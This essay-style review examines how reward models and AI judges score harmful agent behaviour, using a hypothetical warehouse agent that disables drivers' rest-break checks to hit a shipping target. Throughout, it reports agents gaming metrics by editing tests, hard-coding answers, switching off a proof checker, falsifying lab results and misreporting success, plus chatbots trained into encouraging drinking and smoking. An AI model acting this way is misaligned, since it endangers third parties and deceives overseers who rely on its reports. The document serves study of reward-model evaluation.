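The top row shows how RewardBench builds its mathematics pairs, a method that predicted almost nothing. Prediction improved greatly when GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions, probably because the right and wrong answers then looked alike. Using wrong answers from several models also helped a lot, but restyling one wrong answer three ways did not.

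In the bottom row, a reward model gets credit for a problem only if all three right answers outscore all three wrong ones. Averaging over the nine pairs instead gave a slightly lower $r^2$ of 0.89 with the mathematics policy. The strict rule's small advantage fits the theory of best-of-n, in which the highest-scoring bad output causes the harm. The strict rule was less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The designs that tracked $\gamma$ most closely were also not the best predictors of those results. One with an $r^2$ near 0.9 for $\gamma$ reached 0.74 for reinforcement learning, while another design exceeded 0.83.

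These findings suggest that a test with one safe record and one harmful record is a poor design, and each of the four cells should hold several records of similar length from different agents. This extrapolates from math errors to harmful actions. Kim and colleagues also tested their design on safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with safe behavior, while scores from the new design had a positive rank correlation above 0.6. But nine models are too few to rule out chance at that level, and $r^2$ was not significant. "Safe behavior" again meant refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

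Malik and colleagues ran a larger check on RewardBench 2, with 113 reward models. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it picked in best-of-16 sampling. Those answers came from tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall and following instructions. None of the tests measured harm, so the correlation doesn't show that a high-scoring reward model picks safe actions.

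The benchmark was a weaker guide for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained policies with 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Reward models trained from a different starting model than the policy often failed to improve it, even when they scored near the top. This happened, for example, when the reward model started from Llama Instruct and the policy from Tulu, although both descend from the same base model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among the top models on the original RewardBench, a higher score went with worse results after RLHF. A developer who picks a reward model from a leaderboard could therefore end up with a worse policy, even on measures that leave out harm.

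### RewardBench and its successor

The original RewardBench is now mainly of historical interest, but its results show that reward models can favor either compliance with dangerous requests or refusal of harmless ones. Its safety section has 740 pairs. In the 2024 results, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B did well on both kinds of prompt, preferring the refusal for 93.0% of dangerous requests and the helpful answer for 87.2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. UltraRM-13b preferred the helpful answer for 94.8% of the harmless prompts but the refusal for only 18.0% of the dangerous requests. Lambert and colleagues attribute this to training that concentrates on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite problem, preferring the refusal for 93.0% of dangerous requests but the helpful answer for only 41.6% of harmless prompts.

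RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, and most of them come from real conversations that earlier tests had not used. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first version. The best model in the 2025 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%.

The safety part has 450 prompts and is among the easier ones. The 21 top models listed in the paper scored between 88.1% and 96.9% on it, compared with 25% for guessing. Malik and colleagues describe each safety case as one response that declines and three that comply. If every case follows this pattern, a reward model that always favored refusals would get a perfect score, so we can't tell from these prompts how much of the models' success comes from refusal wording.

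The same models did much worse at checking precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, with scores from 35.0% to 66.3%. These scores may be more relevant to the warehouse than the safety scores are, although the link is only an analogy. The rules about rest breaks and the letter u both restrict how to do an ordinary task, and a response can look excellent while breaking either one. If a reward model often misses violations of a plainly stated spelling rule, there is little reason to expect it to detect violations of a rule about drivers' breaks.

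### RewardHackBench

Liu, Bo and colleagues built RewardHackBench to test whether reward models prefer sound answers to faulty ones that look just as good. Of its 1,203 answer pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one fault while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs under the attorneys' supervision. The faulty answers are on average 1.01 times as long as the sound ones, so length explains very little of a model's preference between them. The other 419 pairs come from the harder chat questions in RewardBench.

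Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs. The largest was not the best. InternLM2-reward with 20 billion parameters averaged 79.9%, below a Skywork model with 3 billion. Results for particular faults varied far more than the averages:

| Fault in the legal answer | Lowest score of the eight | Highest score of the eight |
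|---|---|---|
| Invented cases or statutes | 33.9% | 98.4% |
| Padding with legal jargon | 60.9% | 87.0% |
| A missing part of a legal test | 45.7% | 78.6% |
| Burden of proof reversed | 87.1% | 100% |
| Reasoning bent to suit the user | 51.4% | 98.6% |
| Disclaimers in place of an answer | 64.3% | 98.6% |
| Caveats removed | 21.4% | 77.1% |

GRM-Llama-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model that averaged 74.2%, had the lowest figure. It preferred the answer with its caveats intact in 15 of 70 pairs. That is far below chance, even allowing for the small sample, so the model was rewarding the removal of caveats. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM preferred the intact answer in 28 of 70 pairs, which could be chance.

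A caveat protects the reader but makes the answer look slightly weaker, much as the rest-break check protects drivers but reduces punctuality somewhat. It is therefore worrying that all eight models had trouble with missing caveats, while six caught every reversed burden of proof. Catching a reversed burden of proof may only require spotting a contradiction, since the rewriting left the citations and the outcome unchanged. Removing the word "generally" creates no contradiction, so catching the omission requires knowing that the caveat belonged there.

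The pairs are not perfectly controlled. In the paper's example, a tenant faces eviction after complaining about mold and asks, among other things, what procedural steps to take. The faulty answer cites an invented Pennsylvania case, but it also omits most of the sound answer's procedural advice, including the need to file a timely response with the court. A reward model could prefer the sound answer for its fuller procedural advice, without detecting the invented case. The description of the review gives careful criteria for accepting, revising or rejecting a pair, but no rate of agreement among the reviewers.

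### Detecting a hack when asked to look for one

RH-Detect is closer to agent tasks than these benchmarks are. Quan and colleagues built it from parts of eleven public datasets, 92,761 rows in all, and many of the tasks have a stated metric. In one, a program scores a recommendation letter partly by counting positive words, so the writer stuffs it with superlatives. In another, an agent has to write code that sorts documents into groups, but it knows which documents the test will use and hard-codes the expected answers.

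Six language models each rated 5,021 responses and agent records on how likely they were to be reward hacking. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean response about 96% of the time. At a common threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean responses and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. If a developer used GPT-5 Nano's verdicts as a penalty, over a third of clean responses would lose reward.

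The four strongest detectors that covered every source were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on the two datasets of long tool-use records, and the share of hacks they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets also differ from the others in task, length and labeling, so tool use itself may not be the cause.

Detecting reward hacking is also easier than a reward model's usual task. These models were prompted to look for it, whereas an ordinary reward model has to weigh any harm it detects against everything else in the response. In the four-cell example, the reward model detected the disabled check in both columns and still scored B above A. A detector with a perfect AUROC could also score B above A if asked to grade the warehouse's overall performance.

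### How rarely the harm serves the metric

Almost none of these cases offers the choice between A and B. In the safety parts of RewardBench and RewardBench 2, the harm is in the user's request. RewardHackBench and PreferenceHack consist of questions with good and bad answers, and none of the tasks involves raising a number. An invented court case may harm someone who relies on it, but inventing it didn't help anyone reach a target.

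RH-Detect does contain tasks with a score to raise, but the damage in them is usually to the test itself. An agent that rewrites its test so that it always passes has deceived whoever relies on the result. That is a serious fault, but it harms nobody outside the project unless the code is used. A reward model could learn to penalise edited test files, perhaps from the datasets that Quan and colleagues collected, without learning whether a warehouse should let its drivers rest. Benchmarks built from agent trajectories are closer to the warehouse case, because some of them record harm to people who had no part in the task.

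## Tests on records of agents' actions

Unlike a written answer, a trajectory gives a reward model a list of what the agent did, including the commands it ran and the results that came back. Six benchmarks that use trajectories are relevant to the warehouse example. None of them has a reward model choose between a safe trajectory and a harmful one that does better on the stated metric, so each covers only part of that choice. Some pair a safe action with a dangerous one but have no metric to raise. The coding benchmarks have a metric, but the damage is mostly to the test itself. Li and colleagues' scenarios have both a target and a real harm, but their judges used a rubric with instructions to look for violations.

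### Choosing the safer of two actions

*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the earliest test of safety pairs, uses single steps instead of whole trajectories. It contains 1,136 pairs of responses to tasks with images of settings such as web pages, rooms and roads. A language model that can read images judges which response is better. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, so guessing would score 50%.

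Safety accounts for 182 of the pairs. In 100 of them, a web page carries a pop-up designed to lure the agent into an unsafe action. In the other 82, a household robot faces a hazard. One robot, for example, has to put the fork it is holding into a microwave. The table gives results for five of the twelve judges, with their scores on planning tasks for comparison.

| Judge | Pop-ups | Household hazards | Safety average | Planning average |
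|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 61.0% | 39.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.0% | 56.7% | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.0% | 29.9% | 22.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.5% | 51.8% | 37.7% | 69.6% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 49.0% | 54.9% | 51.9% | 47.8% |

Phi-3.5-vision, a small model that scored close to chance on everything, had the best safety average of the twelve models. Guessing would score about 50% on the malicious pop-ups. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much lower, so they must have preferred the unsafe response more often than not. Used as reward models, they would have trained an agent to fall for pop-ups.

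Men and colleagues attribute this to a lack of targeted training in agent safety. They may be right, but they did not test this explanation, and the way they built the benchmark suggests other causes. They had three small models judge ten candidate pairs for each question and kept pairs of medium or high difficulty. Pairs that were hard for the small models also tended to be hard for other models, so the filter probably lowered all models' scores. The filter can't be the whole explanation, because the planning pairs went through it too and GPT-4o still got 73.2% of them right.

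The wording of the tasks may matter more. In the paper's pop-up example, the agent has to locate the words "jump to data folder" on a page. One response points to a menu at the top right, and the other points to a pop-up containing those words. The comparison prompt describes the judge as an evaluator of answers to agent tasks and does not mention safety. On the task alone, the response that found the words could easily look better. In the household example, the robot's instructions ask for a short reminder if the plan is unsafe, so the task text shows that a warning counts. Eleven of the twelve judges did better on household hazards than on pop-ups. The two sets differ in other ways too, but the pattern is consistent with judges giving weight to safety mainly when the task text asks for it, and the warehouse owner's request doesn't mention rest breaks.

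The household pairs also have a weakness. In the fork example, the response with the warning still puts the fork in the microwave. Neither response avoids the harm, so a judge that prefers the one with the warning is rewarding the warning. An agent that disabled the rest-break check and noted the risk at the end of its report might do well by this standard.

Men and colleagues also used five of the judges to steer an agent's search through 100 web tasks. The judges' benchmark scores correlated at 0.981 with the number of tasks the agent completed. That correlation is very high, but it rests on five points and covers only task completion. A developer who relied on it would have picked GPT-4o, which had the highest overall score of the five but preferred the unsafe response in most pop-up cases.

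Those judges date from 2024. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 1,171 pairs of whole trajectories. About 70% of the trajectories in their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, are natural runs by a range of models. A language model produced 22% by making small changes to existing runs, and the other 8% come from rules that insert a particular fault, such as a dropped constraint.

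Only 51 of the pairs concern safety, because convincing bad examples are rare. In these pairs, an agent with software tools receives a harmful request, sometimes after several harmless ones. In the better trajectory the agent refuses properly, while in the worse one it may comply, leak usable details, or start on the harmful work and refuse late. A trajectory's label depends on its worst episode, so good work earlier can't make up for it. Language models produced the labels, and two people then judged the pairs independently and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

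| Evaluator | Type | Safety | Error recovery | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Judge | 84.8% | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Judge | 78.4% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-Plus | Judge | 55.9% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Judge | 40.7% | 74.9% | 66.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Bare number | 58.5% | 69.8% | 69.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Bare number | 56.9% | 75.4% | 66.5% |
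| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Bare number | 53.9% | 65.1% | 65.9% |

The six reward models that output only a single number scored between 49.0% and 58.5% on safety. With 51 pairs, guessing would usually score between about 36% and 64%, so none of the six did measurably better than guessing. One of them, a Skywork model, had the best average in the RewardBench 2 paper, where the top models all scored above 88% on safety. Its ability to pick out a refusal among written answers did not carry over to records of tool use.

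The best judges did much better, and GPT-5's 84.8% is well above chance, but two features of the test may have raised its score. The judges received prompts written for each family of tasks, whereas a reward model trained to output a number takes no such instructions. The better safety trajectories are also much shorter, averaging 1,219 tokens against 2,233 for the worse ones, with about 619 tokens of tool descriptions included in each figure. An agent that refuses has less to do, so length alone could explain some of the score.

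Wang and colleagues found that judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a long run if the earlier turns had been harmless and successful, which they call compliance inertia. For example, an agent that had scheduled trucks well all morning would get lenient treatment for disabling the rest-break check in the afternoon. This is close to the warehouse problem, but there the harm itself produces the gain instead of following good work, which might make it harder still to penalise. They describe the pattern only qualitatively, so its size is unclear.

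Weak judges also tended to favor the trajectory that completed the original plan when a user changed the request partway through. If the owner wrote at noon that every driver must take a break, such a judge might still reward the agent for finishing the morning's schedule.

Most of the models that output only a number were far better at judging how an agent recovered from errors. The Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B scored 75.4%, slightly above the best judge. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models can use explicit signals such as error messages. Disabling a safety check produces no such signal, because the command succeeds and the log continues as normal.

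### Success and harm as separate questions

A judge can also grade harm separately from task success. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), a separate benchmark from the similarly named Agent-RewardBench, contains 1,302 runs by web agents. Experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. Language models then answered the same questions.

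The judges were moderately accurate at identifying successful runs. When GPT-4o could read the text of the final page, 69.8% of the runs it passed had succeeded, and it passed 83.1% of all successful runs. No judge was right more than 14.1% of the time when it flagged side effects.

The 14.1% is hard to interpret without knowing how common side effects were. The published figures are consistent with side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test runs, or about 6.5%, so if a judge flagged runs at random, about 6.5% of its flags would be correct. We can also use these numbers to calculate how often each judge flagged a run without side effects.

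| Judge and what it saw of the final page | Side-effect runs flagged | Clean runs flagged (calculated) | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 44.4% | about 19% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text | 55.6% | about 39% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o, text | 91.7% | about 76% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.3, text | 79.2% | about 74% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, screenshot | 31.9% | about 31% | 6.6% |

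GPT-4o mini flagged clean runs about as often as harmful ones, so its flags were almost useless for telling them apart. GPT-4o caught nearly every side effect, but only because it flagged most runs, whether harmful or clean.

Only 14.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's side-effect flags were correct, but this is partly because few runs had side effects. If half of all runs had them, about 70% of its flags would be correct. Its more serious fault is that it missed over half of the side effects, though it caught 94.5% of the loops. Loops are visible in the list of actions, but recognising a side effect requires some idea of what the user would have wanted left alone.

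These models are old, and newer ones may well do better, but a better model would not fix a problem with the wording of the questions. In this benchmark, a side effect comes from an *unnecessary* action. Buying three extra products counts as unnecessary, but disabling the rest-break check does not clearly count, because that was how the warehouse agent got from 84% to 97%. A judge could correctly answer that the run achieved its goal, defensibly answer that the agent did nothing unnecessary, and so give the run full marks without making a mistake.

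The result therefore depends on whether a judge that recognises harm also counts it when asked about success. The self-grading experiment by Li and colleagues is good evidence that models can recognise harm. Eleven of the twelve models committed violations, and together those eleven marked 247 of their own 298 violating runs (83%) as unethical and passed the other 51.

The 83% probably overstates how much harm the models recognise. A panel of four language models decided which runs counted as violations. At least three of the four agreed on 96.5% of the runs, but no person checked their decisions. Any type of harm that language models generally overlook would therefore be missing from the 298.

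A reward model built from one of these judges might not penalise the violations. As a judge, Grok-4.20 condemned nearly all of the violations it had committed as an agent, so recognising a violation in one role did not prevent it in another. Scoring success is a third role, and a model's ethical judgment might not affect its scores there either.

However, a strong language model might well mark down an agent for falsifying records even when asked to score only success, as many people would with a colleague. A judge has no target of its own to reach, and it reads a finished record in which the harm has already happened. In both respects, scoring success is more like judging ethics than like acting under pressure. The data don't show which view is right, because every judge in the benchmark used the severity rubric.

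The wording of the task could influence a judge in either direction. Each of the 40 scenarios comes in two versions with identical files and tools. The mandated version demands a result, as in "We must ensure that the analysis shows statistical significance". The incentivised version only mentions what depends on the result, for instance that passing a validation script means a good chance of acceptance. gpt-oss-120b's violation rate rose from 27.5% under the incentive to 45.0% under the mandate, and Grok-4.20's rose from 56.4% to 69.2%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 25.0% to 17.5%. Across all the models, the agent broke the rules only under the mandate in 50 cases and only under the incentive in 30.

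Reward models usually read the same prompt as the agent. When that prompt demands a result, hitting the target is part of what the user asked for, so a judge that scores how well the agent followed instructions may give a higher score to a run that hits it. Comparing scores with and without this demand could show whether it leads judges to rate harmful runs higher.

Even a success judge that rejected every violation in this benchmark might still accept action B. In many of the violations, agents faked the metric by deleting audit flags, creating dummy files to satisfy a validation script, inventing patient data or writing in the p-values they needed. The agent that overwrote 25 lab results was supposed to invite eligible patients, and those 25 were not eligible, so a judge that scored only the task would have reason to fail that run. In the warehouse, 97% of the orders do ship on time, and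 the only reason to mark the run down is what happened to the drivers.

Li and colleagues released their trajectories, which could be used for a direct test. In many scenarios, some agents honestly reported that they had missed the target, while others hit it by breaking the rules. A researcher could pair such runs from the same scenario and have judges compare them on success, then overall quality, then ethics. If a judge preferred the honest run only on ethics, its ability to recognise harm would not show that it penalises harm in the other comparisons. Adding edited runs to complete the four-cell design would show whether the judge ignored the harm or gave more weight to hitting the target.

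### Cheating in code

Coding benchmarks are closer to the warehouse case in one respect, because the bad action raises a stated metric. An agent that has to make tests pass can edit the tests, look up the expected answers or extend a time limit that its program would otherwise exceed.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a benchmark of 517 records of coding work, 268 with a reward hack and 249 without. An unrelated method for detecting hacks has the same name. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records, using a list of 54 types of hack and instructions to make each one emerge gradually. Three software engineers then reviewed the records and accepted about 81%. The records average 26 turns and include remarks from a simulated user.

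In the main experiment, models had to find the hacks in records shown either alone or in groups of up to ten. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single records and 63% on groups.

These percentages are macro F1 scores, although the paper sometimes describes the 63% as the share of hacks caught. An F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, and macro F1 averages the scores for hacked and clean records. A judge that tossed a coin would score about 50% if half the records were hacked. Deshpande and colleagues varied the share of clean records in a group from 25% to 90%, and over that range the coin-toss score runs from about 40% to 50%. So 45% is about what guessing would produce, and 63% is modestly better.

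This matters because many reward models, including all bare-number models, score each record alone. An agent that got its program to finish by extending the time limit stands out beside agents that made their programs faster, but on its own the longer limit can look like an ordinary configuration change. The same is probably true in the warehouse, where a jump to 97% looks odd only next to other schedules that reached 84%.

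Comparing records may be less effective during training. In the experiment, detection improved when more of the group was clean, because the hack then stood out. But if training rewards a hack, the policy uses it more often, and eventually most of the records in a group may contain it. Comparison would then help least. This is an inference, since the experiment used fixed records and trained no policy.

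Models also had more trouble with hacks that depend on the meaning of the work than with those visible in the code's form, while people did well on both. In one record, the user trusts the agent too readily and accepts a faulty way of handling interruptions. A judge might take that acceptance as a sign that the work is sound.

### Missing evidence or bad judgment

A reward model may accept a harmful action because the record it scored lacked the information needed to detect the harm, or because it evaluated that information incorrectly. One way to tell is to show the same record to people. If they find the harm, the model's evaluation was at fault, but if they can't find it either, the record is probably missing something.

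By this test, judgment is the main problem in TRACE and in the safety part of Plan-RewardBench. The engineers who reviewed TRACE read the same kind of text as the models and largely agreed about which records contained a hack (a kappa of 0.78). The people who checked the Plan-RewardBench pairs agreed even more closely, while the reward models that output only a number did no better than guessing. Both results call for caution because the researchers discarded records on which the reviewers or the automatic labels did not agree. The remaining records had evidence clear enough to agree on, but a reward model in ordinary use also has to score less clear ones.

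Lù and colleagues describe failures of both kinds. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one. A judge that could not see the page had little basis for rejecting that claim. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge declared that it had bought the cereal, even though the record showed no purchase.

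A third run is harder to classify. The agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim. A careful reader might have noticed the failed attempts, but the agent's account was the most prominent evidence in the record. Any reward model that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled in this way. The warehouse agent could mislead one just by describing the disabled check as "removing a scheduling error", much as the clinical-trial agent's script reported "data quality corrections" after it had overwritten the lab results.

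Showing the judge the final page of a run did not help much. Lù and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with the page as text, as a screenshot, as both, and with neither. The share of its success verdicts that were correct ranged from 60.7% with neither to 64.5% with the screenshot alone, and was slightly lower with both. About 7% of its side-effect flags were correct in every version. This small model apparently could not use the extra information. But the final page may also be the wrong information to add, since an agent can cause a side effect in the middle of a run that leaves no trace at the end.

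In other cases the missing evidence matters a great deal. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to work out which telecom records refer to the same entity. In one accepted run, the agent did this from the data provided. In another, it found the answers in a public code repository, downloaded them and converted them to the required format. Both runs got full marks. No reward model could distinguish the two runs using only the submitted files, because those files don't show where the answers came from.

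A full transcript can mislead in the opposite direction. In a theorem-proving task from the same paper, the agent tried to alter a stored build, gave up, and then got full marks by switching off part of the proof checker. The first attempt looks suspicious but didn't affect the result. Identifying the action that did requires seeing what the testing system received, which the agent's transcript doesn't show.

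Zheng and colleagues therefore record events from the testing system itself, such as who changed a file and what the scoring program read. They searched more than 31,000 public agent runs. People labeled 456 of these runs and found some reward hacking in 69% of them. The difficult part is distinguishing runs in which the agent used a loophole from runs in which one merely existed. Their method, using evidence from the testing system, did this correctly 96% of the time, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the transcript.

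If the comparison covered the whole labelled set and every run was either hacked or clean, a detector that called every run clean would have been right 31% of the time. The transcript-only result is close to that, as we'd expect from a detector that labels a run clean whenever the transcript contains no proof of cheating. The 60-point gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the extra evidence improves accuracy, because the two methods also differ in design and the system that scored 96% was evaluated by its own developers.

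The two kinds of failure need different fixes. If the warehouse log leaves out the command that disabled the rest-break check, training the reward model further on such logs won't teach it to reject action B and may train it to rely on favorable reports, so the developer has to record the command. Better logging won't help if the log already includes the command and the reward model still scores action B higher.

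Some cases need both repairs. In the telecom task, the agent downloaded the answers without breaking any technical barrier or exceeding its permissions, and the file it submitted had the right format, so an automatic check of permissions would have passed the run. A person or model still had to judge that the downloaded files were the answers. Similarly, an event log from the warehouse would show that the agent changed a setting it had permission to change, but either the reward model would have to work out that the setting kept tired drivers off the road, or the owner would have to write that down.

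## Experiments that train or select against a learned score

A fixed test measures how a reward model scores existing records. During training, the policy produces new records, and the algorithm trains it to repeat whatever scores well. An error that affects one test record in a thousand can therefore affect most of the records the policy produces by the end of training. Picking the best of many samples has a similar effect, as the earlier best-of-n calculation shows. So researchers also optimise a policy against a reward model and then check the results with a different measure.

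Most of these experiments measure wrong or poor answers. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) come closest to measuring harm in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained chatbots on predicted user satisfaction and measured how strongly the chatbots encouraged people to do things like drink or smoke. Unlike the warehouse case, none of the experiments gives an agent a stated metric that it can raise by harming someone else.

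### A large reward model in place of people

Having people check the results of every training run is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for them. The gold model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. They treated the gold score, which takes almost no compute, as the truth.

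At first the two scores rise together. Then the gold score levels off and falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's output probabilities are from the starting policy's. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it.

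Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 (invented values). Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. With 60,000 samples, $d$ is still only about 3.2 and the gold score is 1.16. The gold score returns to its starting level when $d$ reaches 5, which would take roughly 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning can reach a much larger $d$ because each step changes the policy that produces the next samples, but it also needs a larger $d$ for the same gain or loss in gold score.

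Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it later fit results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

If the proxies' errors were just independent noise of the usual kind, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average, so the gold score would rise more slowly but never fall. Because the gold score did fall, the paper concludes that such noise can't be the full explanation. The most likely explanation is that the proxy's worst errors are among the outputs it scores highest, which is also where the theory of best-of-n predicts the danger.

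Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods still overoptimize, and that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits their results, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

Training the proxy on more comparisons raises the highest achievable gold score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest achievable gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If that pattern continued, another 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about a tenth as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did. The exact form is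 uncertain, since plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992). The experiments also only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, without training any policies.

These curves don't measure harm that the gold model fails to penalize. The 2022 gold model was the InstructGPT reward model, which was trained on the judgments of labelers who had put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm. If both the gold model and the proxy had rewarded disabling a rest-break check, both scores would have risen and the experiment would have recorded an improvement.

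### Chatbots trained to please users

Eshuijs and colleagues measured harm separately from the reward. They trained eleven open chatbots, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated settings. The reward model was another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which predicted from each conversation how the user would rate the chatbot's reply from 1 to 10.

Half of the users in each setting were easy to exploit (the paper calls them "gameable") because they liked replies that were bad for them. The judge's instructions stated what each of these users wanted. One, for example, "would like to drink and is looking for a reason to justify it". The other users were open to sound advice or, in the political setting, wanted a balanced answer.

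In Therapy Talk, the chatbot works for a therapy app and reads notes about the user. One user is a marketing manager who has missed deadlines because of hangovers and is considering a glass of wine to help her focus on a project. According to the notes, she tends to follow authority figures without question. In Action Advice, a general chatbot talks to people who are considering a harmful habit for the first time, and only their writing style shows how much they want approval. An aspiring model asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and a trained chatbot replies that the user would be a fool not to try it. In Political QA, the chatbot can please users by endorsing their politics.

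The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several replies to each prompt (five here) and makes the policy more likely to produce those that score above the group's average.

GPT-4.1 mini scored each reply for harm, based on how strongly it encouraged the problem behavior or, in Political QA, agreed with the user's politics. These scores were not used in training. The three researchers also rated 150 replies, and the model's ratings matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched one another's, though the model rated the advice replies as less harmful than they did. For each chatbot, the researchers subtracted the average harm score with other users from the average with exploitable users, and recorded the largest gap during training.

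| | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign that a user is easy to exploit | Notes on the user's character | Approval-seeking style | Entrenched political views |
| Correlation of chatbot size with harm gap | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| Variation in reward explained by the harm score | 5% | 29% | 65% |
| The same, with features of the wording added | 24% | 48% | 70% |

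Larger chatbots did less harm in Therapy Talk and more in the other two settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step. When they told the chatbot it was a therapist, larger chatbots no longer did more harm. When they also added notes on the user's character and removed the differences in writing style, the results came close to those in Therapy Talk. Larger chatbots seem to respond better to explicit signs to be careful, and they are also better at noticing that somebody wants approval.

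The researchers then looked at what the judge had rewarded in 15,636 replies to exploitable users. Cautious phrases and refusals lowered the reward in all three settings. Suggesting a doctor or therapist lowered it in the two advice settings, while asking the user questions raised it. In Political QA, words like "however" raised it, although the researchers had expected signs of balance to lower it. Many of these replies stated the opposing view and then explained why the user was right.

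Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the reward allows harmful behavior but does not require it. The judge predicted satisfaction, and a reply can be satisfying for reasons unrelated to harm, such as asking a good question. Some of the larger chatbots earned high rewards in Therapy Talk with low harm scores.

Even so, encouragement tended to get a higher reward, since the harm score was the strongest predictor of reward in two settings and the second strongest in Therapy Talk. The harm score's share in Therapy Talk was only 5%, but the chatbots wrote few very harmful replies there, and the researchers warn against concluding that the judge would have rewarded harm any less. The usual ways of being careful lowered the reward. In the advice settings this was partly by design, because the judge's instructions said that users hate replies that refuse to engage.

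The judge's instructions also limit how far the study's results apply to reward models in general. The judge was told to rate replies as someone who wants an excuse to drink, so its high score for encouragement probably predicts that person's rating accurately. The mistake is using that rating as the goal. A judge of overall quality might have scored the same reply lower. Li and colleagues gave their judges the opposite kind of instruction, to look for violations, so neither study tests a reward model that has to weigh harm against results without being told how.

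It is also unclear how well the simulated ratings match those of real users. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the same ratings, it came within one point of the original judge only 12% of the time.

Tests run before training predicted harm poorly. The Qwen chatbots with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began Therapy Talk with a harm gap of zero. The 4-billion model stayed at zero for half of the training, then became more harmful than the two smallest models. Most standard safety benchmarks didn't predict the harm gap either. The clearest exception was a test of how readily a model adopts the user's opinion, which predicted the gap well in Action Advice.

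Earlier safety training seemed to protect the larger chatbots in Therapy Talk. Two 7-billion-parameter models without that training developed harm gaps like those of the smallest chatbots. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest this is because safety training makes harmful replies rare, and GRPO can't reinforce a reply the policy never produces.

### Which errors a policy exploits first

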